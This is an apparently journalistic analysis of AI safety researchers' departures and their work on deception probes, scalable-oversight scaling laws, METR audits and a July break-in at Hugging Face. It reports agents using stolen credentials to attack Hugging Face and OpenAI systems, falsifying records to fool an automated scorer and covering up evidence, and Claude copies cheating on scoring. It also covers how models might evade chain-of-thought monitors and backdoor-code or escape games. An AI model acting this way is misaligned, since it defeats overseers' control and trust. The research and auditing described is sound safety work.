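Smith and colleagues considered several ways to get better examples. Researchers could look for any statement that a model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also train a false belief into a model and study how the model lies about that belief. But they would have to check that the training had worked, which is difficult if the model hides its beliefs well.

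The most practical option today is to read the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, researchers can clearly label the example as deceptive. This works because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But a detector developed from such examples may learn to recognise only written plans. More capable models might plan without writing anything, put their reasoning in code, or reason in a form other than language.

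That limitation also affects the safeguards OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, which rely heavily on monitoring chains of thought. These safeguards should work as long as models write down what they are doing. A reliable probe would be most valuable once models stop writing this down, but by then researchers would have lost their best source of labels for testing it.

The three authors accepted that a detector trained on easy cases might also work on hard ones. But they argued that nobody could confirm this, and that a company is unlikely to pause an expensive model because of an alarm it has no reason to trust. A probe also needs a pattern in the activations that different deceptions share, and there may not be one, because a model might produce each deception in a different way.

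They were more hopeful about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. The Hugging Face incident has since provided better material than researchers had in 2025. Some of the agents falsified records because they expected an automated scorer to read them. That looks more strategic than a dog's whining, since it depended on what the agents thought their audience would conclude. The agents' written reasoning also gave investigators direct evidence of why they did it. But because the agents wrote about their deception openly, the incident does not help test a detector for deception left out of the written reasoning.

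### How far this supports Chughtai's warning

According to Kanchwala, Chughtai wrote in his September post that the present understanding of how to train AI to want what people want is extremely limited. His own research was mostly about a closely related question, how to tell what a trained model is doing. The two are connected because developers who cannot detect deception cannot tell whether their training has removed it or has taught the model to hide it better.

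On detecting deception, the research supports Chughtai. Ten months before his warning, he and his co-authors wrote that the field lacked the examples it needed to test a detector, and they explained why in enough detail for other researchers to challenge their reasoning. Evidence from the rest of Nanda's team also deserves weight because much of it went against the researchers' own hopes. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before cutting back.

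The same research shows that the field can progress quickly when it has a clear target. Better probe designs cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 3%, and Google used the results. Anthropic repaired a misleading safety test without understanding the model in depth. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda did not think detecting deception was hopeless. "Extremely limited" therefore fairly describes how well researchers can explain a model's motives, but it is too harsh for what they can do with the knowledge they have. These papers appeared between February 2025 and January 2026, so they cover little of what researchers learned in the eight months before he posted.

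The papers give less direct support to Chughtai's other claim, that capabilities are improving much faster than the understanding of alignment, because none of them compares the two. But greater capability did make some safety tests less reliable when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. The history of these probes gives a modest reason to share that worry. A probe that worked acceptably on short prompts failed almost completely on long ones, and the researchers could repair it because they had test prompts with known answers. If a deception detector failed on a much more capable model, they would have to discover the failure before they could repair it.

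## Engels's research on weaker systems supervising stronger ones

Probes are one way to monitor a model whose work people can no longer check. Another is scalable oversight, in which a weaker AI system that people trust supervises the stronger one. Developers hope to repeat this step, using each model they trust enough to supervise a more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety calls this plan bootstrapping.

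Engels was a graduate student when he wrote *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) with David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. They tried to work out how often a weaker system would succeed in supervising a stronger one. In their online summary, they pointed out that other dangerous industries have numerical safety standards. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Companies that hoped to bootstrap their way to safe superintelligence, by contrast, had mostly offered only qualitative arguments.

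### Elo ratings

The team measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. If an overseer's rating is d points above its opponent's, then

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the two ratings are equal, d is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time. At 400 points below, the chance is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%.

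Every model in the study had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The team then had the models play games against one another and calculated two more ratings for each, for skill at overseeing and for skill at evading oversight.

Engels and his co-authors wanted to find out how general capability translates into these two skills. They expected a line with three parts. The line starts flat, because a model too weak to follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly more capable. It then rises as extra capability improves play, and flattens again once no better play is possible, as in tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players would always draw.

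They first tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. All three parts of the line appeared in the results.

### The four oversight games

The team then used 14 language models in four games that resemble supervision more closely, though not every model played every game. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points above the overseer in general capability.

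| Game | The overseer's task | The opponent's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As villagers, discuss and vote to find the killer among them | Kill villagers one by one and avoid suspicion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | Argue for an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Insert a flaw that passes the normal tests but makes the program fail on one chosen input | 10.0% |
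| Wargames | Stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping | Gain trust and escape | 9.4% |

Overseers in Debate did barely better than chance, although the game looks much safer than the others. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. These figures also assume the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, rather than a weak model directly overseeing a strong one.

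On Chatbot Arena, a gap of 400 points would mean that people preferred the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

More encouragingly, as models became more capable in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, their skill at overseeing grew faster than their skill at evading oversight. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. If this trend continues and the capability gap between the overseer and the system it watches stays the same, supervision in these games should get easier as both improve.

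In Backdoor Code, by contrast, models were worse at hiding flaws than at finding them but improved faster at hiding them, so a future model might be better at sabotage than at catching it. Most of that improvement came from more capable models producing working backdoors more often. Working backdoors written by stronger models were no harder to detect. The evaders' advantage may therefore stop growing once models can write working backdoors nearly every time. The team tested models from 2025 and earlier, and today's models, which are much better at programming, may already be close to that point.

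### How long a chain should be

Suppose the most capable model people trust is G points below the system they want to oversee. They could bridge the gap in one step, or in n smaller steps through intermediate models. The chain works only if every step succeeds.

In the simplest version of the team's model, both skills rise one point for each point of general capability. If overseers also have an advantage of a points over an equally capable opponent, then

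P(every step succeeds) = [1/(1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

Adding a step makes each step easier, because G/n shrinks, but it also adds another chance to fail. The table applies the formula to a gap of 800 points, using two invented values of a.

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Success if overseers have no advantage | Success if overseers have a 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 24% |
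| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 0.6% | 66% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 5 | 160 | 0.2% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 65% |

A chain of four steps nearly triples the chance of success when the game favours overseers, but otherwise every extra step lowers it. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage, and their simulations suggested the same when evaders have one. In games that very strongly favour overseers, the best number of steps approaches one for about every 174 points of the gap, which would mean about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

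The four games fit this pattern. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best chain got longer as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best across a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best again beyond it, because highly capable evaders had overtaken the overseers. According to the team's online summary, even the best chains almost always fail once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. Debate is an exception only because the judge can still be right about half the time by guessing.

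The paper also covers the case where developers have to succeed repeatedly. If each round of supervision has a 10% chance of failing permanently, the chance that developers are still in control drops to half after about 6.6 rounds. That would take about six and a half years if each round took a year, or about 20 months if AI systems built their successors every three months.

Engels and his co-authors called the chance of failure in a single round the "Compton constant." In an apocryphal story, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

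### How much weight the percentages can bear

The Wargames result relies on extrapolation and does not show that a superintelligence has a 90% chance of escaping. General ratings in the study ranged over 274 points, from 1103 for the weakest model, a small Llama model, to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o. Every figure for a 400-point gap therefore comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that neither skill levels off, although the team's theory predicts that both eventually will.

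The games also differ greatly from real supervision. The researchers told the models to deceive because they could not retrain commercial models to do so, and a model that developed that goal during training might behave differently. They tested only single steps of supervision and used those results to calculate how longer chains would perform. In a real chain, a flaw that one overseer missed could also compromise the next, and the team acknowledged that such links between steps could make errors either build up or shrink.

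Real developers would also have tools that the overseers in these games lacked. They could read a model's activations with probes, for example, which should improve their odds.

The broad pattern is more believable than the numbers. Supervision got harder as the gap widened, and it was much easier to sustain in some tasks than in others. Earlier research found a similar pattern. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones found that oversight works in some conditions but fails when the gap gets too large.

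### What later studies found

Much of the research since then has been about debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with the critic than with only the first model's defence of its answer, mainly because it approved fewer wrong answers.

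The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. The judge's general capability did not predict where debate would help. This is a problem for Engels's approach, which predicts success from general ratings. But Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so the finding is suggestive at best. They also found that one round of criticism did about as well as a full debate, which would reduce the computation needed for this kind of oversight.

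People seem to benefit more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the correct statement from a pair 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Listening to a single advocate did not improve their accuracy. The final figure is still low for a choice between two answers, although the study was designed so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

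Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Using several AI judges did not significantly help. When all the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

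In a chain of overseers, people can supervise only the first step or two, and AI systems have to judge the rest. Carro and colleagues give little reason to think that adding more copies of a weak overseer would make up for its weakness.

Other researchers have studied supervision through training, which Engels and his co-authors left for later work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a weak model helped train a stronger one. The score was 0 if the stronger model was no better than the weak model after training and 1 if it reached its full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working largely on their own, looked for ways to raise that score and did better than a human team. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in a production model. Anthropic also wrote that the copies had cheated on the scoring in ways it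 did not anticipate.

The single-step games did not cover agents that take many actions in a row. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for supervising such agents.

### The premise it bears on

The press reports of Engels's September post do not mention this paper. It bears most directly on his claim that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe enough to build their successors. Bootstrapping is one of the main proposals for doing that, and in these games it usually failed when the gap between the weaker and stronger systems was large. This result is weak evidence that bootstrapping will fail in practice, but much stronger evidence that nobody can yet show it will work, which is all Engels's claim requires.

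Yicai reports that Engels has long put the chance of losing control of AI at more than 20%. The paper does not supply that figure, and says researchers would need more realistic games before they could estimate such a risk. According to the same report, Engels also believes that AI systems have recently become less aligned. If he is right, a chain of supervision may be weakest when a model that has just passed supervision becomes the supervisor.

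The paper also partly supports his call for a controlled pace. Smaller jumps between generations would let developers use more intermediate overseers, but in the team's model this helps only where overseers have the advantage. Researchers would also have to use the extra time to find tasks and tools that favour the overseer.

Even a good chain works only if companies use all of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight AI research needs from the oversight it gets, and notes that companies may skip oversight because it takes money and time. In the invented example with a 600-point advantage, a company that left out the three intermediate models to save time would cut its chance of success from 68% to 24%.

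## BlueDot Impact and METR, the nonprofits they joined

AI companies decide for themselves how much oversight to carry out, and outsiders usually can't tell how much they do. Engels joined METR to check on the companies from outside. Chughtai joined BlueDot Impact, which teaches people who may go on to work on the problem.

### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot Impact grew out of a Cambridge reading group, according to Happenstance's *Will Saunter*, a profile of one of its co-founders. The nonprofit teaches AI safety and biosecurity. Its chief executive founded two of its projects, AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals, according to The Org's *Dewi E*. Saunter has published project ideas that biosecurity students can use to finish a course, so the teaching seems to include practical work.

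AFP reported Chughtai's move without giving a job title. He wanted to help more people work effectively on catastrophic AI risk, which follows from his warning. If alignment is behind partly because few people work on it, a researcher who trains ten others may achieve more than one who keeps working alone. Chughtai also knows which approaches disappointed his old team, and could save students from spending years on them.

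For a course to reduce risk, several things have to happen:

1. Somebody learns something that they would not have learned otherwise.
2. They change their plans because of it.
3. They find a job or a grant that lets them act on the new plans.
4. Their work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Counting the graduates who end up in AI safety would overstate a course's effect, because people who apply for a course on AI risk are often already interested in such work. For example, if 100 graduates later work on AI safety but 80 would have done so anyway, the course added only 20. A good evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways.

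Graduates may also struggle to find work if the field has too few experienced researchers to supervise them. Chughtai was one of those researchers, and any time he spends teaching is time away from research. He also fears that time is running out, and someone who begins studying alignment in late 2026 may need a year or more to become useful. If superintelligence is only a few years away, it makes most sense to teach people who can contribute quickly, such as experienced programmers, security specialists and government officials.

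Even graduates who find good jobs may not reduce the risk. Some will probably join frontier companies, where they might make models safer but might also help their employer compete. The companies also attract people who already study the danger. One METR researcher left for OpenAI, believing it was a better place to model recursive self-improvement, and published some opinions the day before starting in case they became difficult to express later. If a course sends its best graduates to the companies, the public may have fewer experts who can speak freely.

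### What METR measures

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. According to Yicai, Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded it. METR began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

METR's best-known result, summarised in its *Why donate?*, is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. METR measures length by the time a task takes a skilled person. Six years is a little over ten doublings, which multiply the length by about 1,250, for example from one minute to nearly 21 hours.

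More recently, METR has studied whether agents might act in ways nobody intended, and whether developers could detect and contain them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they concluded that the agents in use there could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing, and might have had a motive to do so.

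METR published this before the July break-in gave the public a clear example of the danger. The match is not exact, because OpenAI had started those agents itself, but METR had identified the right kind of danger, one inside a company rather than in a released product.

### Engels's three questions

Engels plans to study three questions at METR, according to Kanchwala:

- Where does misalignment arise during training?
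- Are present safeguards adequate?
- Is the industry on track to solve alignment at all?

He had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, though at either company he could probably have seen more of its model training than he can from METR. Yicai reports that he chose METR because he was increasingly convinced that the situation was not under control. He told an interviewer, "There are no adults in the room".

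Researchers trying to find where misalignment arises would ideally compare versions of a model saved at different points in training to see when the bad behaviour appears. Engels's old team had done similar work, and reported in a research update listed on his forum page that extremely simple AI agents could reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between two models. But only a model's developer has the saved versions and the records of what each stage of training rewarded.

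The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks independent investigators would need. They would have to run every model involved, reproduce the misbehaviour in similar situations, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. They would try to trace it to particular reinforcement learning runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

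Safeguards are easier to test from outside. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a three-week exercise in March in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found new ones. One successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard is inadequate, but even a safeguard that withstands every test may have a weakness that a future model could find.

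The hardest question is whether the industry as a whole is on track. Better access would not be enough to answer it, because there is no agreed measure of progress on alignment. It might be easier to show that the industry is not on track than that it is. If the same kind of misbehaviour kept returning in new models after developers thought they had fixed it, that would be good evidence of a problem across the industry.

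### Benton's reasons

Joe Benton left Anthropic in late August, within about a week of Engels's departure from Google DeepMind. Yicai describes Benton as the former head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, so he and Engels had both worked on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, had been Benton's manager.

Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thought that just holding AI progress at its present pace, rather than the much faster pace the companies want, could be a success. He was optimistic that the technical means to do this could be built, but he found political will and legal protection missing, since companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust liability. That risk is also a practical obstacle to Chughtai's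 proposal, because a joint slowdown resembles the agreements between competitors that antitrust law exists to prevent.

Benton doubted that political will would appear while people outside the companies could not see what was happening inside them. He joined METR partly to show that independent checks are possible. He also wanted companies to:

- disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to recursive self-improvement,
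- report near-misses as well as safety incidents, under stricter requirements, and
- adopt safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, with outsiders checking that they comply.

More openness could also lead rivals to speed up, so Benton's plan works only if governments and voters react more strongly than competitors do. Still, enforcing a slower pace would probably require a way to measure it.

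### Who pays METR

Donations provide most of METR's money. Its first large institutional support came from The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) set out plans to use the money to test how well AI systems can act as autonomous agents. Other donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

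METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it does not take donations from frontier company employees or donations made at their direction. In this respect it is more independent than a financial auditor, whom the audited company usually pays. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, which is valuable. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several of them provided this for research even when METR was not carrying out a specific evaluation.

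A bigger concern is that METR needs the companies' permission to do its most important work, which might make its staff reluctant to criticise them, though their record so far suggests otherwise. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used a model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In one experiment, experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

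Anthropic kept working with METR after this review, which is encouraging. But a company that wants to look responsible can tolerate criticism of its reasoning, and it might react differently to a finding that it should stop training a valuable model.

### Access on the companies' terms

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and wrote that it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how, by 2026, four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but had no editorial control over the report.

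Companies have good reason to be careful about what they share, since a leak could help competitors or attackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, which came later, attackers probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believed neither incident exposed sensitive information.

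Redactions are less of a problem when the evaluator has seen the full text. METR (2026) had the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers could learn whether METR thought the redactions were reasonable, but they had to trust METR, and METR had to trust that Anthropic was showing it everything relevant. After a review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game them.

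### The Hugging Face investigation

These limits affected the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In late July, METR set out the access that a thorough investigation would need. Its researchers got considerably less access than that, and published their findings a month later.

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said its own researchers could not use it either. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and focused on the last week. It left out the earlier episodes during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but they could not answer Engels's first question, which was what part of training had made the agents behave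 that way.

Readers raised several of these points in comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One complained that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned for two days of on-site work, then invited the investigators back twice when the data was insufficient. OpenAI was more flexible than the critics implied, but it still decided how much the investigators saw.

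The short schedule also made the investigators depend on AI. OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of computing, which they used mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to check the summary, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators found no evidence that either AI was deliberately covering for the attackers, but lenient reviews can still hide problems unintentionally.

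One reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, end the arrangement or invite someone else next time. The reader praised the investigators and wanted them to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law to require it if necessary. The criticism is fair about OpenAI's power over the arrangement, but it goes too far if it implies that the findings favoured OpenAI, since they included the falsified records.

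### Testing before release

METR cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Tests before release would also have missed much of the danger in July, when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research model attacked Hugging Face. METR had published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks earlier, on 26 June, but a check on models due for release would not have covered the research model. METR had warned in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before release.

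Even a government body may need a company's consent to review its models. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

An evaluator without legal powers can still embarrass a company. When METR reported in November that Anthropic's development had sped up, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Dario Amodei's public appeals to slow down. This pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and a company that doesn't care can refuse to give METR access.

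### Anthropic's access pledge

In an essay published three days after Semafor's report, Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed giving independent evaluators access to frontier systems. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its models.

Permanent access could remove one of METR's main weaknesses. An evaluator with such access would not need an invitation for each investigation and would be harder to punish for a critical report. It could also monitor a model over months instead of seeing it for a few days before release.

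METR has done a lot of work on Anthropic since then. On 22 September it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in October it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, and in November it published its estimate of how fast the company was improving its models. But this work is weak evidence that Anthropic has kept its promise. METR had tested and reviewed Anthropic's models before September, and its eleven weeks of work on the November estimate probably began before the promise. METR's staff also did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves for that estimate, though one might have expected them to if they already had the same access as employees.

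The value of the pledge depends on details such as which evaluators qualify, whether they can use models still in training, and whether Anthropic can withdraw it. Access "like an employee" may also be narrower than it sounds, because most employees of a large AI company can't see everything. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that even its own researchers could not use the model that mattered most. To study how misalignment arises, Engels would need training records, saved versions of the models and conversations with the people who ran the training, in addition to finished models.

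### Their work since leaving

The September posts are the best-known things either man has published since leaving Google DeepMind. The research on probes, deception and oversight came earlier.

Engels is now on METR's technical staff, and METR lists Benton there too. METR has since published work related to Engels's question about safeguards, though its summaries do not name him. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident and how to anticipate others like it. A week later, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

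## Robert O'Callahan's resignation and the case for leaving or staying

Chughtai and Engels both left Google DeepMind to continue working on AI risk elsewhere. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned on 25 September 2026, was an engineer, not a safety researcher. He left mainly because he no longer wanted to contribute to his team's work, which was developing chips to make AI much cheaper and faster to run. He thought AI was already advancing far too fast.

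O'Callahan, who lives in New Zealand, announced his decision on X and published on his blog the letter he had sent to colleagues that day. Business Insider reported on the letter and on a longer essay of his. 凤凰网 relayed Business Insider's report in Chinese. Google declined to comment.

In the letter, O'Callahan wrote that he liked his colleagues and enjoyed being well paid to solve interesting problems. But he didn't think the team's ultimate goal was good for people at present, and he had doubts about where AI would eventually lead. He is a Christian, and he wrote that a follower of Jesus should not ignore the effects of his work.

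The longer essay dealt with superintelligence. O'Callahan thought many of the warnings were worth taking seriously. He considered the risk of doom real but uncertain, and found the uncertainty itself alarming. He argued that people had a moral duty to work very hard to reduce the risk, and that it was probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future inherently irresponsible.

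O'Callahan's argument rests on fewer assumptions than Chughtai's. Chughtai claimed that researchers were not on track to solve alignment in time, which requires a view of how hard the problem is. O'Callahan had to assume only that nobody should impose a risk of this kind on everyone else while its size is so unclear. A critic could reply that delay also does harm, since people will die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. That objection is weaker against a short delay than a long one, because a late cure is still worth having, while extinction is irreversible.

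It is less clear whether the industry's conduct was a reason to leave his own job. Cheaper chips let companies run more agents and experiments, and if a shortage of computing power is keeping AI from rapidly building its own successors, better chips would ease that shortage. They would also make safety measures cheaper, such as having a second model check the first one's work. Which effect is larger depends on how companies spend the savings, and companies in a race have a strong reason to spend them on capability.

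### Why he had stayed

O'Callahan had held most of these views for at least ten months. On 10 November 2025, he wrote publicly in *AI And Jesus In Late 2025* (O'Callahan, 2025) that he worked for Google DeepMind and believed AI would "most likely be disastrous for humanity". He had just spent three weeks visiting company offices around the world, where he asked colleagues about mass unemployment, human irrelevance and extinction.

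Most of O'Callahan's colleagues believed they were moving quickly towards AGI and that it would devastate paid employment. He had prepared to argue against the idea that AGI would help workers without replacing them, but nobody really defended it. His colleagues generally doubted that AGI would do more good than harm. They also thought it was inevitable, and reasoned that "if we don't do it, someone else will, and we'll probably do it better". He didn't think he had met anyone strongly confident that humanity would avoid disasters and be glad of AGI. The most relaxed were those who expected AGI to take a long time.

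These conversations were informal. O'Callahan raised the subject every time, and some people may have agreed with a worried colleague out of politeness. But he had heard that some of the strongest critics of AI had already left the company, so the people he met may have been less worried than the workforce had once been. The conversations are good evidence that such doubts were common among the people he spoke to, but they cannot show what share of the company held them.

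He was considering resignation "almost every day" at the time. He stayed because he thought his work was quite far removed from improving AI's capabilities. He thought it would probably only increase the amount of AI that companies could run, and would do so over a relatively long period. He added that he would have to keep re-examining the good and harm he did.

By September 2026 he was describing his team's work as a direct attempt to make AI far cheaper and faster. In the published extracts from his letter and essay, he does not explain what had changed. His work might have moved closer to the models, or he might have come to judge the same work more harshly as AI advanced. It is less likely that he had become more certain of disaster, since he had called it the most likely outcome in 2025 but stressed how uncertain the risk was in 2026. The two statements are not quite about the same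 thing, though, because the disasters he discussed in 2025 included mass unemployment.

His faith alone did not settle the matter either. He ended the 2025 post with a passage about Esther, the biblical queen who used her position at court to save her people, and who had perhaps gained it "for such a time as this". Her story is an example of the good an insider can do, but ten months later his faith was part of his reason for leaving.

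### Turner and the Pentagon contract

O'Callahan admitted that he had once missed a chance to use such a position. During his trip he almost spoke to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who began running Google DeepMind the following August, and he called himself "too much of a coward" for not doing so. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned in June 2026, tried much harder to influence the company.

Turner began his campaign in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and wanted the company to stop. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Turner shifted his focus to preventing Google from accepting a contract without such limits.

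He reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen to a few people it could hardly replace. The most important was Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. He also persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

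Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for how Google could sell AI to governments within limits. It would have ruled out uses such as choosing targets without human control, but allowed others, such as missile defence. A review body appointed by the chief scientist would have advised on contracts. Google could have overruled it, but would have had to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to assess the proposal. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign a contract allowing all lawful uses.

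The press reported on 27 April that Google had signed a classified AI contract. Turner wrote that the contract's wording about what the military "should not" do was not binding. More than 600 employees had signed a letter against such contracts. Turner signed it too, although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

Turner wrote that he left because Google DeepMind "broke its founding promise" when it sold AI to the Pentagon with no limits on its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026) gave the same reason that July in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. So did the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, which recalled that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen. Any report that counts Turner among the people who quit over extinction risk therefore gets his motive wrong.

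The confusion is understandable, because Turner worked on AI safety and thought the contract made a catastrophe more likely. He argued that developers catch deceptive models partly by reading their chains of thought, and that a military data centre cut off from Google would by default have nobody trained to do this. A misaligned model there would be weakly supervised and close to powerful decision-makers and infrastructure. But he put this argument in an appendix, in reply to a question he expected from readers. He acted because of the killings, the weapons and the surveillance.

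In July, O'Callahan knew of one other person who had left over the contract, a director of security for Google's Android system. In early August, Axios reported that several employees had said publicly that they resigned because of it.

### Influence from the inside

Hassabis has defended staying involved by arguing that it is better to have a seat at the table. Turner asked what the seat had produced. Hassabis had been present for every contract in question, yet the classified one contained no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner allowed that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but he thought that people who sign a pledge and stay when their company crosses the line teach everyone to ignore their next pledge.

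This is strong evidence about one decision. Turner had good access, a detailed proposal and hundreds of supporters, and he still lost. But Google was under heavy pressure from the US government at the time, which will not be true of every decision about safety tests or training. Turner also described some successes. Google dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested, and more recently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. According to a New York Times report he quotes, the Google signatures on the brief for Anthropic made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on the company.

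Insiders can also press people outside their company to act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" AI development. Such a petition is persuasive partly because the signatories still have their jobs, so a company cannot discount them as disgruntled former staff. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly they feel.

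### Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published the appeal *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October 2026, less than two weeks after O'Callahan resigned.

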